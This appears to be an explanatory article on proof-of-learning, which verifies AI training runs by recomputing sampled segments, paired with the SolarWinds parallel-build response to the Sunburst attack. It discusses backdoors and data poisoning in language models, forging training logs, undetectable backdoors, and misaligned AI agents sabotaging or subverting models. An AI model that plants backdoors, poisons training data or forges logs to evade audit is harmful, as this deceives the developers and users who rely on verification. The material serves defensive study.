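# Proof-of-learning: verifying how an AI model was trained by recomputing parts of the run

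## What a training log records and what recomputing it can show

Proof-of-learning is a family of methods for checking how someone trained an AI model. The trainer saves copies of the training state at intervals and logs the data and settings used in between. A verifier, who usually has far less computing power, later picks some of those intervals, reruns them and compares the results with the log. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues named the idea and proposed the first protocol for it in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021).

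To check how a model was trained, a verifier needs more than the finished model, which is only a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and test its behaviour, but the file does not show which data the trainer used, whether the holder trained the model or copied it, or whether someone altered the weights along the way. A verifier could repeat the whole training of a small model. For a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, that costs too much, so the verifier can repeat only a sample of the run.

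### One training step

A trainer starts from random weights and changes them in many small steps. In each step the trainer:

1. draws a batch of examples from the training data
2. runs the model on the batch and computes the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct ones
3. computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly
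4. applies the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes, and so updates every weight.

In the simplest version, with W for the weights, L for the average loss on the batch and η for the learning rate (a small number that sets the size of the change), step t is

W(t) = W(t−1) − η · ∇L(W(t−1)).

Language models usually need a more elaborate optimizer. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of 1.61 billion weights with one called AdamW. For each weight, AdamW keeps two running averages, called moments, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It moves the weight by roughly the first average divided by the square root of the second, so the change depends on earlier batches as well as the current one.

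Runs with similar numbers of steps can differ greatly in size. Jia and colleagues trained a small image classifier for 78,000 steps on batches of 128 pictures. Training Open-1B took 80,957 steps, most of which covered 4.7 million tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and used 48 GPUs for almost 28 days.

### What a checkpoint must hold

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the training state at one step. People often use the word for the weights alone, and for running the model the weights are enough. For continuing the training exactly as it went, they are not. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *REPLAYAUDIT*, a system for checking fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model) by an outside provider, list what a usable checkpoint contains:

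- **The weights.**
- **The optimizer's moments.** Two runs with identical weights but different moments will move apart at the next step, even on the same batch.
- **The step counters and the position in the learning-rate schedule.** Open-1B's learning rate rose for 667 steps and then fell slowly to a tenth of its peak, so the same gradient produced a different change early and late in the run.
- **The state of the random-number generator.** Many recipes make random choices during training, such as cropping or flipping a picture.
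- **The position in the data.** For Open-1B this meant the number of documents already taken from each source, the state of the generator that mixed the sources, and a leftover piece of text waiting for the next batch.

Donaghy and colleagues stored each weight in two bytes and each of the optimizer's two moments for that weight in four, so the moments took up four times as much space as the weights.

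The steps between two consecutive checkpoints form a segment. To recompute a segment, the verifier loads the checkpoint at its start, feeds in the logged batches in the logged order, applies the updates and compares the result with the checkpoint at the segment's end. Donaghy and colleagues released a checkpoint every 100 steps, which divides their run into about 810 segments. A verifier can recompute segment 500 without recomputing the 499 before it, because the starting checkpoint contains everything from earlier steps that affects later ones.

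If someone tampers with the weights in segment 200 and the trainer continues normally from there, segments 201 to 810 will all pass, because each is computed correctly from corrupted weights. Only recomputing segment 200 will reveal the tampering. Xia and colleagues make the same point about audits of single steps.

### Why two honest runs differ

Computers hold most of these numbers in floating-point format, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds after each operation. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 is 100.4, which rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it starts from the right, 0.4 + 0.4 is 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 is 100.8, which rounds to 101. The order of addition changes the answer, although neither calculation contains a mistake.

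Every matrix multiplication in a neural network consists of long sums, and the order of addition depends on the hardware. A GPU splits a sum across thousands of parallel lanes and combines the pieces in its own pattern, while an ordinary processor may add from end to end. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), results also differ between kinds of GPU because software libraries select different routines for different chips and multiplication circuits handle intermediate digits differently from one generation to the next. Results can vary between runs even on a single machine. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) names two causes: automatic selection among algorithms, and operations in which parallel threads add to a shared total.

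Differences between a training run and its repeat begin in the last digits, but they grow because each step starts from the result of the one before. Jia and colleagues repeated a complete run with the same starting weights, batches and settings. The distance between the two final models was 0.955 times the distance between models trained independently from different starting weights. When they instead recomputed single steps from saved checkpoints, the ratio was about 0.001.

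A large mismatch at the end of a short segment is evidence of cheating, but a mismatch between two finished models is not. The verifier still has to set a tolerance, which is the largest difference it will accept as honest numerical noise. If the tolerance is tight, the verifier will reject honest trainers whose hardware rounds differently, but loosening it leaves room for manipulation. Xia and colleagues object to any tolerance, arguing that an adversary can accumulate small shifts within it.

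The alternative is to remove the noise. A computation is deterministic if it gives the same bits every time on the same hardware and software, and bitwise reproducible if it also gives the same bits on different kinds of hardware. In 2021, Jia and colleagues found that the deterministic settings then available helped only to a limited extent. The drift over a full run fell to 0.569 for one network but did not fall for a larger one, and the settings slowed training and reduced accuracy by more than a percentage point. The tools have since improved. Xia and colleagues recomputed 2,100 fine-tuning steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights and matched every bit, provided that the verifier used the same type of accelerator and the same software. Bitwise reproducibility takes more engineering, and Open-1B is the first language model whose makers designed the whole training run to achieve it.

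### Hashes, Merkle trees and commitments

Recomputation proves little if the trainer can rewrite the log after learning which segments the verifier wants to see. The usual safeguard is a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, often of 256 bits. A given file always produces the same string, and changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files that produce the same string.

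When a trainer saves a checkpoint, it can therefore publish the hash that day and keep the checkpoint private. If the verifier later asks for the checkpoint, it hashes the file it receives and compares the result with the published hash. A hash published this way is called a commitment. Xia and colleagues also mix a random number into each record before hashing it, which prevents an outsider from testing guesses about the record's contents.

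Trainers with many checkpoints can combine the hashes in a Merkle tree. With eight checkpoints, the trainer hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash, the root, is left. Publishing the root commits the trainer to all eight checkpoints. To show that checkpoint 5 belongs to the tree, the trainer provides the checkpoint and three other hashes: that of checkpoint 6, that of the pair 7 and 8, and that of the group 1 to 4. The verifier hashes the checkpoint, combines the result with the other hashes step by step, and checks that the final hash equals the published root. For a run the size of Open-1B, with about 810 checkpoints, ten hashes are enough, or 320 bytes. A hash chain is simpler. Each new record includes the hash of the previous one, so changing an early record alters every later hash.

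The segments to be recomputed should be chosen only after the trainer has committed to the log, because a trainer who knew the sample in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the others. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking training in scientific work, therefore has the trainer publish a Merkle root first, then draws the sample using randomness that does not exist until afterwards, such as the next block of a public ledger.

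A commitment fixes a record but doesn't guarantee that it is true. A trainer can hash invented checkpoints as easily as real ones, and Xia and colleagues warn that a valid hash is no evidence that anyone performed the computation. Hashes also detect only exact equality. The hash is enough if the verifier reproduces the trainer's weights bit for bit, but a single rounding difference produces a completely different hash, so a verifier who allows a tolerance needs the logged weights themselves.

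The log must also be continuous, with each segment beginning at the checkpoint where the previous one ended and the last ending at the model the trainer delivers. Otherwise a trainer could log one run honestly and deliver the model from another. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol as described does not yet require this, although comparing the committed hashes would be enough to check continuity.

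### Three claims about a training run

People who speak of verifying a training run may mean any of three claims:

- **The computation took place.** The trainer spent the effort that the log describes.
- **Each step followed the declared recipe and data.** The batches, learning rate and other settings were those in the log.
- **Nothing undeclared went in.** No extra data, update or edit affected the model at any point.

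Jia and colleagues set out to show the first two. Proof that the work took place matters most in disputes over who owns a model, since a thief has the weights but did not pay for the training. It also matters to anyone who spreads training across strangers' machines. A client who pays a company for fine-tuning also needs proof that the company followed the agreed recipe, because it can do real work and still save money by using smaller batches or a cheaper base model.

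The claim that nothing undeclared went into the run covers the whole run, so it is much harder to support with a sample. Suppose a verifier recomputes ten randomly chosen segments of Open-1B's 810. If the trainer had fabricated half the run, all ten draws would miss the fabricated half about once in a thousand tries. If someone had altered only one segment, the ten draws would have a 1.2 per cent chance of including it. Nguyen and colleagues make the general point that such a spot-check limits how much of a run a trainer can fake but gives no such assurance about any particular segment.

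An attacker may need only one segment to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears. One way to do this is data poisoning, which means planting harmful examples in the training data. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At the average document length in Open-1B's data, 250 documents come to about 340,000 tokens, or 7 per cent of one ordinary step. They would therefore fit in a single step, though their effect might not last through the rest of training.

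Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, aim to guarantee that the trainer made no undeclared updates. They distinguish showing that the trainer used a given example, which takes one log entry, from showing that the trainer did not, which takes a log that accounts for every update. Researchers who compare models on a test need the second kind of evidence, since a model trained on the test questions will score well for the wrong reason. Organizations that worry about backdoors in a model they intend to rely on need it too.

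Inspecting the finished weights is not a reliable substitute. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a method that can often identify part of a trigger phrase from a fine-tuned model's weights without running the model. But an attacker who knows the method can train the model to suppress the pattern it relies on without weakening the backdoor. There is also a firmer theoretical limit. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains the two standards cryptographers use. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if nobody can find it by querying the model, and white-box undetectable if nobody can find it even with full access to the weights and training data.

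Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that one class of networks can contain a white-box undetectable backdoor, which lets its owner change any input heavily while barely changing the output. Networks in this class have a fixed random first layer and limits on how far later layers can stretch or shrink their inputs. Ordinary language models fall outside the class because their first layer is trained along with the rest.

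The proof matters for training logs because the attacker plants the backdoor by changing only how the random numbers for the first layer are generated. The data and every update are exactly those of an honest run, so recomputing all the segments would not reveal the backdoor. Jia and colleagues test whether the starting weights look like draws from the declared distribution, but in this construction the planted weights are statistically almost identical to honest ones. A log therefore has to let the verifier regenerate the starting weights, for instance from a published seed, as Donaghy and colleagues do.

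### A dishonest trainer and an intruder

Most of this literature assumes that the trainer is the adversary. Xia and colleagues consider a provider who may skip steps, substitute a cheaper model, falsify the learning rate, insert data or rewrite the training history afterwards. Such a trainer controls the machines and writes the log, so it can produce a forged log, which passes the check although the run it describes never took place. All three claims are in doubt, and the verifier must be someone other than the trainer.

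Banerjee and Aarne consider an honest developer whose systems someone else has compromised. They name foreign states, insiders, terrorist organizations and misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. Some would want to sabotage the model to make it less capable, and others to subvert it so that it serves them while appearing normal. The developer already knows that it paid for the computation, but it needs to know whether its cluster carried out the declared steps and nothing else. It can act as its own verifier because it has all the data and code.

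Whether recomputation helps this developer depends on how the intruder tampered with the model. If the intruder changed weights or inserted a batch on the training cluster, recomputing that segment on a clean machine from the declared data will give a different result. If the intruder trained a poisoned model elsewhere and swapped the files, the developer can detect the substitution without recomputation by signing checkpoints and verifying their origin at each stage, as Banerjee and Aarne recommend.

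Recomputing a training run does not reveal poison that was already in the declared data. Banerjee and Aarne describe how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories in 2025, and how the text reached the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 and gave users a way around its safety restrictions. The researcher needed no access to the developer's systems. A verifier who recomputed that training from the same data would reproduce the flaw, and every segment would pass. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their audit of Open-1B can establish what went into the model but not whether it was harmless.

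Recomputing also fails to reveal tampering if the intruder has altered the training software and the developer recomputes with the altered copy. The second computation has to run in an environment that the intruder has not reached. SolarWinds adopted parallel builds, which are separate compilations of the same program, for the same reason after intruders tampered with its software.

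## SolarWinds: building the same software in parallel after Sunburst

SolarWinds, a software company in Texas, sells Orion, which organizations use to monitor their networks. Three versions released between March and June 2020 contained Sunburst, malicious code that opened a way into customers' networks. Intruders added Sunburst during the build, the automated process that compiles the source code programmers write into the files customers install, so it was not in the company's own source code.

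In January 2021, SolarWinds dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019 in *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST*. A few months later, the company reported evidence that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before October 2019, when they tested whether they could insert code into an Orion release. They began inserting Sunburst on 20 February 2020 and removed it from the company's systems that June. SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020. The SVR, a Russian intelligence service, probably directed the intruders, according to WHYY's *A ‘worst nightmare’ cyberattack*.

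Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. Some customers never installed the download, and others installed it on servers without internet access, where Sunburst could not contact its operators. A sample of internet address lookups suggested that only a very small proportion of the remaining servers had communicated with the intruders.

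### How Sunspot altered the build

The intruders inserted Sunburst with a second program, Sunspot, which they installed on a SolarWinds build server. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes how it worked:

1. Sunspot started whenever the server started, and checked every second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft program that runs the compilation.
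2. When it found the program running, it read from the computer's memory which project was being compiled, and continued only if the project was Orion.
3. It hashed one source file, InventoryManager.cs, and stopped if the hash was not the expected one.
4. It made a backup of the file and put a version containing Sunburst in its place before the compiler read it.
5. When the compilation ended, it restored the original file.

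The hash check in step 3 protected the intruders, because inserting their code into an unexpected version of the file could have broken the build and led developers to investigate. They switched off compiler warnings around their own code for the same reason. They also gave Sunspot a stop signal that let it finish any swap in progress before it quit.

SolarWinds confirmed that the intruders never modified its source code repository, so a developer who read the source code before or after the build would have found nothing wrong. The company then signed the compiled software as usual. A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, so the signatures on the malicious versions were valid. Ramakrishna (2021), the company's new chief executive, told a US Senate committee in *Written Testimony of Sudhakar Ramakrishna* that code signing had "proven to be inadequate".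 A commitment to a training log has the same limit, because it can show that the log has not changed since the commitment but not that the log was accurate when it was committed.

### The Next-Generation Build System

SolarWinds added a first check to Orion on 25 January 2021. According to its white paper *Setting the New Standard in Secure Software Development* (2022), the company traced the compiled files back to their source files and compared the source files' hashes with those in its repository. The file that Sunspot swapped in would have had the wrong hash. By July 2021 the company had also recreated its build environment in Amazon's cloud. That month it shipped the first products from a redesigned system, which it announced in June 2022 as its Next-Generation Build System.

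The first of the redesign's four principles is that build environments should be short-lived. Sunspot had survived on the old server by restarting at every boot. The new system creates an environment for a single task and destroys it when the task ends, so any malware inside it disappears too. An intruder who wanted to stay would have to corrupt whatever creates the environments.

The second principle is deterministic output. Compilers and packaging tools often write the build time into the files they produce, so two untampered builds made at different times have different hashes. SolarWinds removes timestamps and similar data where the tools allow it. Some products ship as Microsoft installer files, which cannot be made deterministic, so the company compares the components inside them. For example, its Database Performance Analyzer ships in such an installer, but all the code that runs is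 in Java files that the company can reproduce exactly.

The third principle is to build in parallel, in separate environments, and the fourth is to keep a signed record of every build step. SolarWinds describes three environments:

| Environment | What happens there | Who has access |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Everyday builds from the source code repository | Developers and security operations staff |
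| Validation | The same build again, with no connection to the internet | Almost nobody; a few operations staff, through audited channels |
| Security | Scans and other security checks | The security team, which decides what the checks are |

According to SolarWinds' 2023 information sheet *Secure by Design*, no single person has access to all three build environments. Developers control what they build but not how the company checks it. SolarWinds rejected two popular commercial build services because they let developers define every action, so a rogue employee among its more than 500 engineers could have switched off the checks.

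The company's descriptions of what it compares do not agree. In the white paper, the standard and validation environments each sign a receipt for every step and send it to a common database. Staff can query the database to check whether a given version of the source code produced the same files in both environments. The SolarWinds information sheet instead lists validation and security as the pair compared before release. In The Daily Swig's *SolarWinds' CISO on the legacy and lessons of Sunburst*, Tim Brown, the company's security chief, described three builds: a fast one for developers, a security build and a slower validation build. The white paper gives the most detail, and both it and the information sheet describe the third environment's work as scans and checks. SolarWinds therefore most likely makes two full builds of each product and runs a separate set of security checks.

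### What the comparison requires

If an intruder installs Sunspot only in the standard environment, the compiler there reads the altered InventoryManager.cs, while the compiler in the validation environment reads the original. The two builds produce different files, so the comparison exposes the tampering even if nobody knows what Sunspot is. To escape detection, the intruder would have to make the same change in both environments or corrupt the comparison. Brown told The Daily Swig that an insider would need accomplices, because no one person has access to every environment.

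Comparing parallel builds works only if the builds match when no one has tampered with them. Otherwise staff would see a mismatch after every build and could not tell tampering from noise. The intruders had altered a part of Orion written in C#, a Microsoft language, and according to the white paper, Microsoft was still working on making its build tool's output fully deterministic. SolarWinds could therefore reproduce its Java products exactly before it could do the same for its C# code. By 2023, SolarWinds reported deterministic builds for most of its files.

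Repeating the work also has to be affordable. Compiling a program again costs little compared with writing it, but training a frontier model again would double its largest computing expense.

The environments must also be independent. If an intruder has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into each of two environments, and breaking into one doesn't help with the other, the chance of breaking into both is 1 per cent. If one stolen password opens both, the chance is still 10 per cent. Intruders at 3CX, a maker of telephone software, collected passwords and moved through the company's network until they controlled its Windows and macOS build environments, according to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*. Those environments built different versions of the product, so 3CX had no duplicate builds to compare, but the case shows that the same intruders can reach more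 than one build environment in a company.

SolarWinds separates passwords and access rights, which makes such movement harder. It is less clear how much the software differs between its environments. In 2021, SolarWinds wrote that an attacker would have to repeat the attack across "multiple heterogeneous environments". But the white paper describes duplicates that all run Tekton, an open-source build framework, and SolarWinds considers it an advantage that many identical copies of Tekton are easy to install. An attacker who found a flaw in Tekton could try it against every copy.

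### What matching builds cannot reveal

Two builds will match if both start from the same malicious source code. In 2024 a backdoor came to light in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that many Linux systems include. According to *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024), an analysis of that case, C programmers commonly prepare the release archive by hand, with source code slightly different from the code in the public repository. The paper concludes that making the build reproducible does not help if the archive is compromised. SolarWinds relies on other controls to keep malicious code out of its source, chiefly a rule that a colleague must review code before it enters the repository. Recomputing a training run likewise fails to detect poisoned data, because the recomputation uses the same data.

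A component that all the builds share can also carry malicious code into each of them. SolarWinds acknowledges this risk and cites the January 2021 compromise of Codecov, a tool that many other companies used when building software. SolarWinds now has builds take components from an internal store instead of downloading them directly from the internet, and it checks that a component's code hasn't changed without a new version number. These measures reduce the risk, but they don't rely on comparing the builds.

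The compiler is a shared component too. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, warned in 1984 that checking source code does not protect against untrusted code elsewhere. *Reproducible Builds and Insights from an Independent Verifier for Arch Linux* (2025) explains that independent builders who all use the same compromised compiler can produce identical malicious files. Some programmers therefore work on bootstrappable builds, which start from as few ready-made programs as possible and compile everything else, including the compiler, from source code.

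*Closing the Chain* (2025) draws on 106 reports about the attacks on SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j, a widely used logging component, and matches the attackers' techniques to 73 security tasks recommended in ten published frameworks. An organization that adopted all 73 tasks would still be vulnerable. The tasks that scored highest were restricting access by role, monitoring systems and protecting the boundaries between them.

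### Reproducible builds and outside checks

Open-source programmers had been comparing separate builds for years before SolarWinds called its parallel build process "first-of-its-kind". *Reproducible Builds* (Lamb and Zacchiroli, 2021) defines a build as reproducible if the same source code, dependencies and tools give identical files in any environment. Bitcoin and the Tor privacy network adopted reproducible builds early. In 2014 a volunteer project set out to make all of Debian, a large Linux distribution, reproducible, and by 2021 more than 95 per cent of Debian's roughly 30,000 packages could be built reproducibly.

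To test a package, Debian's developers build it twice in deliberately different environments. They set the clock 18 months ahead for the second build, reverse the order in which the computer lists files and vary about 30 conditions in all. If the outputs still match, none of those conditions affects the result. Debian also publishes a record of each build that lists the exact versions of the source code and tools and the hashes of the output. Anyone can recreate the environment from this record, repeat the build and compare hashes. Lamb and Zacchiroli imagine a community of builders announcing their results separately, so that an attacker would have to take over at least half of them to mislead users who trust the majority.

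These records serve the same purpose as the settings and batch lists in a training log. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) separates two requirements that apply to both. The process must give the same result when someone repeats it, and an outsider must be able to recover enough information to repeat it.

SolarWinds repeats its own builds, which helps an honest company find an intruder. But customers have to trust SolarWinds' account of the comparison, because they do not have Orion's source code and cannot build it themselves. The Linux Foundation's *Preventing Supply Chain Attacks like SolarWinds* recommends reproducible builds that independent organizations verify, and calls them the only strong countermeasure its author knows of. Few people verify builds this way, even for open-source programs. *Reproducible Builds for Quantum Computing* (2025) notes that reproducibility alone brings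 users no security benefit and that very few independent verifiers exist.

Debian has gone further than most. Debian's *bits from the release team* (2026) announced in May that its software now blocks new packages that nobody can reproduce and existing ones that stop being reproducible, with exceptions granted on request. Opinion in industry is more divided. *S3C2 Summit 2025-03* (2025) records a meeting where some practitioners saw little value in getting the same output from two builds and preferred verifiable records of how a build was made.

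No outside organization appears to have published a technical test of the SolarWinds system. The US government created a Cyber Safety Review Board in May 2021 and ordered it to start with the SolarWinds attack, but ProPublica found that it never did. In 2023, SolarWinds said the system meets US government guidelines for secure software, based on its own assessment, which found a few exceptions where the company uses other controls instead. SolarWinds also says that internal and external teams stage mock attacks on its build environments. Ken Arora, an engineer at the security company F5 quoted in The Cyber Post, thinks the new system would have made it much harder to tamper with the build unnoticed. His opinion is informed and fits how Sunspot worked, but he did not test the system.

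## Proof-of-learning: the scheme of 2021

Few trainers can afford to repeat a large run in full, as SolarWinds does with its builds, so Jia and colleagues designed proof-of-learning to recompute only a sample of segments. The trainer trains as usual and only has to keep additional records.

### Two uses

The first use is to settle who owns a stolen model. Suppose a company trains a model, an insider copies the weights, and both claim to have trained it. A court or another trusted arbiter acts as the verifier and asks each of them for a training log. The company has the intermediate weights, but the insider has only the final ones. *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) compares the trainer, who owns the model because they spent computing power on it, to someone who owns a car because they paid for it.

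Some companies instead watermark a model by training it to give unusual answers to a few secret inputs. Watermarks can make a model less useful, and thieves can sometimes remove them. A training log has neither problem, but it protects only the model itself and models made by training its weights further. The log does not link the model to a new one trained on its answers.

The second use is to check outsourced training. A model's owner may spread the work across machines that belong to other people. Each worker receives a few batches, computes some training steps and returns the result. A faulty GPU or a saboteur can return wrong weights and disrupt the whole run. Here the worker is the trainer and the owner is the verifier, who recomputes some of the steps to check the worker's results.

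Both uses require the same ordering of expected costs:

cost of verifying ≤ cost of training ≤ cost of forging

The scheme requires that verifying a log take no more computation than training, since otherwise the verifier could simply train the model. It also requires that forging a log take at least as much computation as training, so that a thief can't produce one for a stolen model without doing the work. Most of the disagreement about the scheme concerns this second requirement.

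### The four records

Jia and colleagues define a proof-of-learning as four ordered sets of records, (W, I, H, A), indexed by training step:

- **W, the weights.** The trainer saves them every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval.
- **I, the batch indices.** These list which training examples went into each batch.
- **H, the data signatures.** These are hashes of the examples in each batch.
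- **A, the auxiliary settings.** They include the model's architecture, the optimizer, the loss function and the learning rate.

The signatures matter most when the training data is private. The trainer can publish the hashes and show the verifier the data only if a dispute arises. Without the hashes, a trainer could publish a false log and later invent data that makes its steps look correct.

The code that Jia and colleagues released differs slightly from the definition. It hashes the whole dataset once instead of hashing each batch. It also saves the state of the optimizer and the learning-rate schedule in every checkpoint, because the networks in the experiments were trained with momentum, a running total of recent gradients.

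### Logging and checking a run

The trainer draws random starting weights or loads an existing model, then trains as usual while keeping the four records. At the end, the trainer encrypts the log so that only the verifier can read it, signs it, and publishes it or its signature with a timestamp. A thief cannot read the log, and any copy the thief republishes will have a later timestamp.

The verifier then:

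1. checks where the starting weights came from
2. measures how far the weights moved in each segment
3. picks the Q segments with the largest movement in every epoch, which is one full pass through the training data
4. obtains the data for those segments and checks it against the hashes
5. recomputes each segment and rejects the log if any result is too far from the logged one.

For a segment that starts at step t, the test in the last item is

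d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) ≤ δ

where W′ is the recomputed result, W is the logged one, d is a measure of distance and δ is the tolerance. A common choice for d is the ℓ2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the weights.

The first check depends on how the trainer began. For random starting weights, the verifier uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to measure how well the values in each layer fit the distribution the trainer declared, and rejects the log if even one layer fits badly. The test is sensitive enough that one of the two networks in the experiments failed it after an average of seven training steps and the other after a single step, when both were still barely better than guessing.

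A trainer who started from an existing model must supply a log for that model too. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps, log those steps honestly and claim that the stolen weights were random ones that happened to work well. The earlier model may need a log for its own starting point, and so on. The verifier accepts the chain only if every log in it passes, so if each honest log has a 99 per cent chance of passing, a chain of ten has about a 90 per cent chance.

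### An example with one weight

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss (w − 3)², which is lowest when w is 3. The gradient is 2(w − 3). With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step replaces w with

w − 0.1 · 2(w − 3) = 0.8w + 0.6.

Starting from 0, an honest trainer who saves the weight after every step logs 0, 0.6, 1.08 and 1.464. Now suppose the trainer writes 1.4 in place of 1.08. The verifier recomputes each step from the value logged at its start:

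| Step | Logged start | Recomputed end | Logged end | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.08 | 1.4 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.72 | 1.464 | 0.256 |

With a tolerance of 0.01, steps 2 and 3 both fail, because the false entry is the result of step 2 and the starting point of step 3. If the trainer had continued honestly from 1.4 and logged 1.72, only step 2 would fail.

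A verifier who can recompute only one step checks the one that moves the weight most. In the false log the weight moves by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.064, so the verifier picks step 2 and finds the false entry. If the false entry were 1.0 instead of 1.4, the movements would be 0.6, 0.4 and 0.464. The verifier would then pick step 1, find it correct, and accept the false log. Checking the largest updates works only if false entries cause unusually large movements.

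### Choosing the tolerance

The one-weight example has no numerical noise, so any small tolerance will do. In real training the tolerance has to be larger than the noise but much smaller than the distance between unrelated models. To measure that distance, Jia and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and batches. They call the average distance between the two finished networks the reference distance, d_ref. It is large because a deep network has many sets of weights that work about equally well, and separate runs end at different ones. In the one-weight example, by contrast, every run would end near 3.

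They then divide the largest difference between recomputed and logged weights by d_ref. The result is the normalized reproduction error:

‖ε_repr‖ = max over t of d(W′(t+k), W(t+k)) / d_ref

An error near 0 means the verifier can closely reproduce the logged segments. An error near 1 means the recomputed weights are as far from the logged ones as an unrelated model's would be, so no tolerance can separate honest logs from false ones.

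Advice on where to set the tolerance δ varies, which shows how little the scheme itself determines it. The paper suggests the average size of a few gradient updates and adds that the law could prescribe a range. In the one-weight example the average honest update is 0.49, so a verifier who followed that suggestion would accept the false entry of 1.4. In *Arbitrating the integrity*, Jia and colleagues put δ at about a hundredth of the reference distance, which is much stricter. The default in their released code, which users can change, is an ℓ2 distance of 10, about a seventh of the reference distance for the smaller of their two networks.

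### How closely the verifier can reproduce a segment

Jia and colleagues tested the scheme on two image classifiers. They trained ResNet-20, which has about 270,000 weights, on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They trained ResNet-50, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training pictures in a hundred classes. Each run lasted 200 epochs of 390 steps. The paper does not name the GPUs, so its claim that the scheme tolerates differences in hardware is hard to judge.

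| ℓ2 measurements | ResNet-20 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference distance | 71.4 | 58.2 |
| Normalized error, recomputing single steps | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Normalized error, repeating the whole run | 0.955 | 0.815 |
| The same with deterministic settings | 0.569 | 0.816 |

The error grows with the number of steps in a segment, from the single-step value to the whole-run value. With one checkpoint per epoch, it was still well below 1, and for ResNet-20 it was below the 0.569 that deterministic settings gave over a whole run. The learning rate made little difference unless it was as high as 1, when training became unstable.

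Jia and colleagues conclude that a trainer can save one checkpoint per epoch, which is common practice and needs no extra storage. However, the tolerance must always exceed the reproduction error, so the verifier has to accept larger differences when the segments between checkpoints are longer. Longer segments also take more computation to verify.

### Storage and verification costs

A run of E epochs with S steps each produces E·S/k checkpoints. The verifier recomputes Q segments of k steps in each epoch, or E·Q·k steps in all. As a share of the training run this is Q·k/S. The trainer can therefore save storage by making k larger, but the verifier's work grows in proportion. For ResNet-20, with four bytes per weight and one segment checked in each epoch, the formulas give:

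| Steps between checkpoints (k) | Checkpoints | Storage for weights | Share of run recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78,000 | 84 GB | 0.3% |
| 39 | 2,000 | 2.2 GB | 10% |
| 390 | 200 | 0.2 GB | 100% |

To avoid extra storage, the trainer has to save only one checkpoint per epoch. Each epoch is then a single segment, so checking one segment in every epoch means repeating the whole run, which saves the verifier no computation. With the defaults in the released code, k = 100 and Q = 2, the verifier recomputes about half of the training run.

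Jia and colleagues halve the storage by saving each weight in two bytes instead of four, which adds very little error. But the formula counts only weights, and saving the momentum as well, as the released code does, roughly doubles the size of each checkpoint.

The verifier also needs the training data for the segments it checks. If the trainer has kept the data private, the share of the dataset that the verifier can expect to see is

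1 − (1 − Q·k/S)^E.

With k and Q both set to 1, the verifier recomputes only 200 of the 78,000 steps but sees about 40 per cent of the pictures, because each epoch uses the whole dataset in a new order. With k = 39, it sees almost all of them. The paper acknowledges that trainers may not want to share their data and suggests cryptographic methods that let two parties compute together without revealing their inputs, though these require more computation.

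### Why the scheme checks the largest updates

Updates in honest training are usually small, because a large step can overshoot the point where the loss is lowest. A thief who wants to save work has to get from random starting weights to the stolen model in fewer steps, so at least one of them is likely to be large.

Jia and colleagues tested this by joining two logs of real training. Acting as the thief, they trained a new network from random weights for a limited number of steps. They also trained the stolen model for one more epoch, which produced a slightly different model that worked about as well. Every step in the combined log was correct except the jump from the new network to the stolen model.

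The jump was about as large as the reference distance and far larger than any update from honest training. A verifier who checks the largest update in each epoch will find the jump after recomputing 200 steps, while one who picks 200 of the 78,000 steps at random has a 1 in 390 chance.

The advantage disappears if the thief knows the rule and prepares for it. The paper points out that a thief who knows Q could train with a very high learning rate for Q steps in every epoch. Those steps would be genuine but also the largest, so the verifier would check only them. The paper suggests using a larger Q, adding some random checks, or testing the model's accuracy during training, which such large steps would probably reduce. Nguyen and colleagues instead draw the segments at random after the trainer has committed to the log.

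### Why forging should be expensive

Jia and colleagues give the thief considerable advantages. The thief knows the final weights, the architecture, the optimizer and the other settings, and can read and alter the training data. The thief does not know the random choices made during training, such as the starting weights and the order of the batches. A thief in this position could try to:

- reproduce the owner's log exactly
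- find a different log that ends at the stolen weights and in which every step is valid
- write a log with invalid steps that the verifier fails to notice
- change the stolen model slightly and produce a valid log for the changed version.

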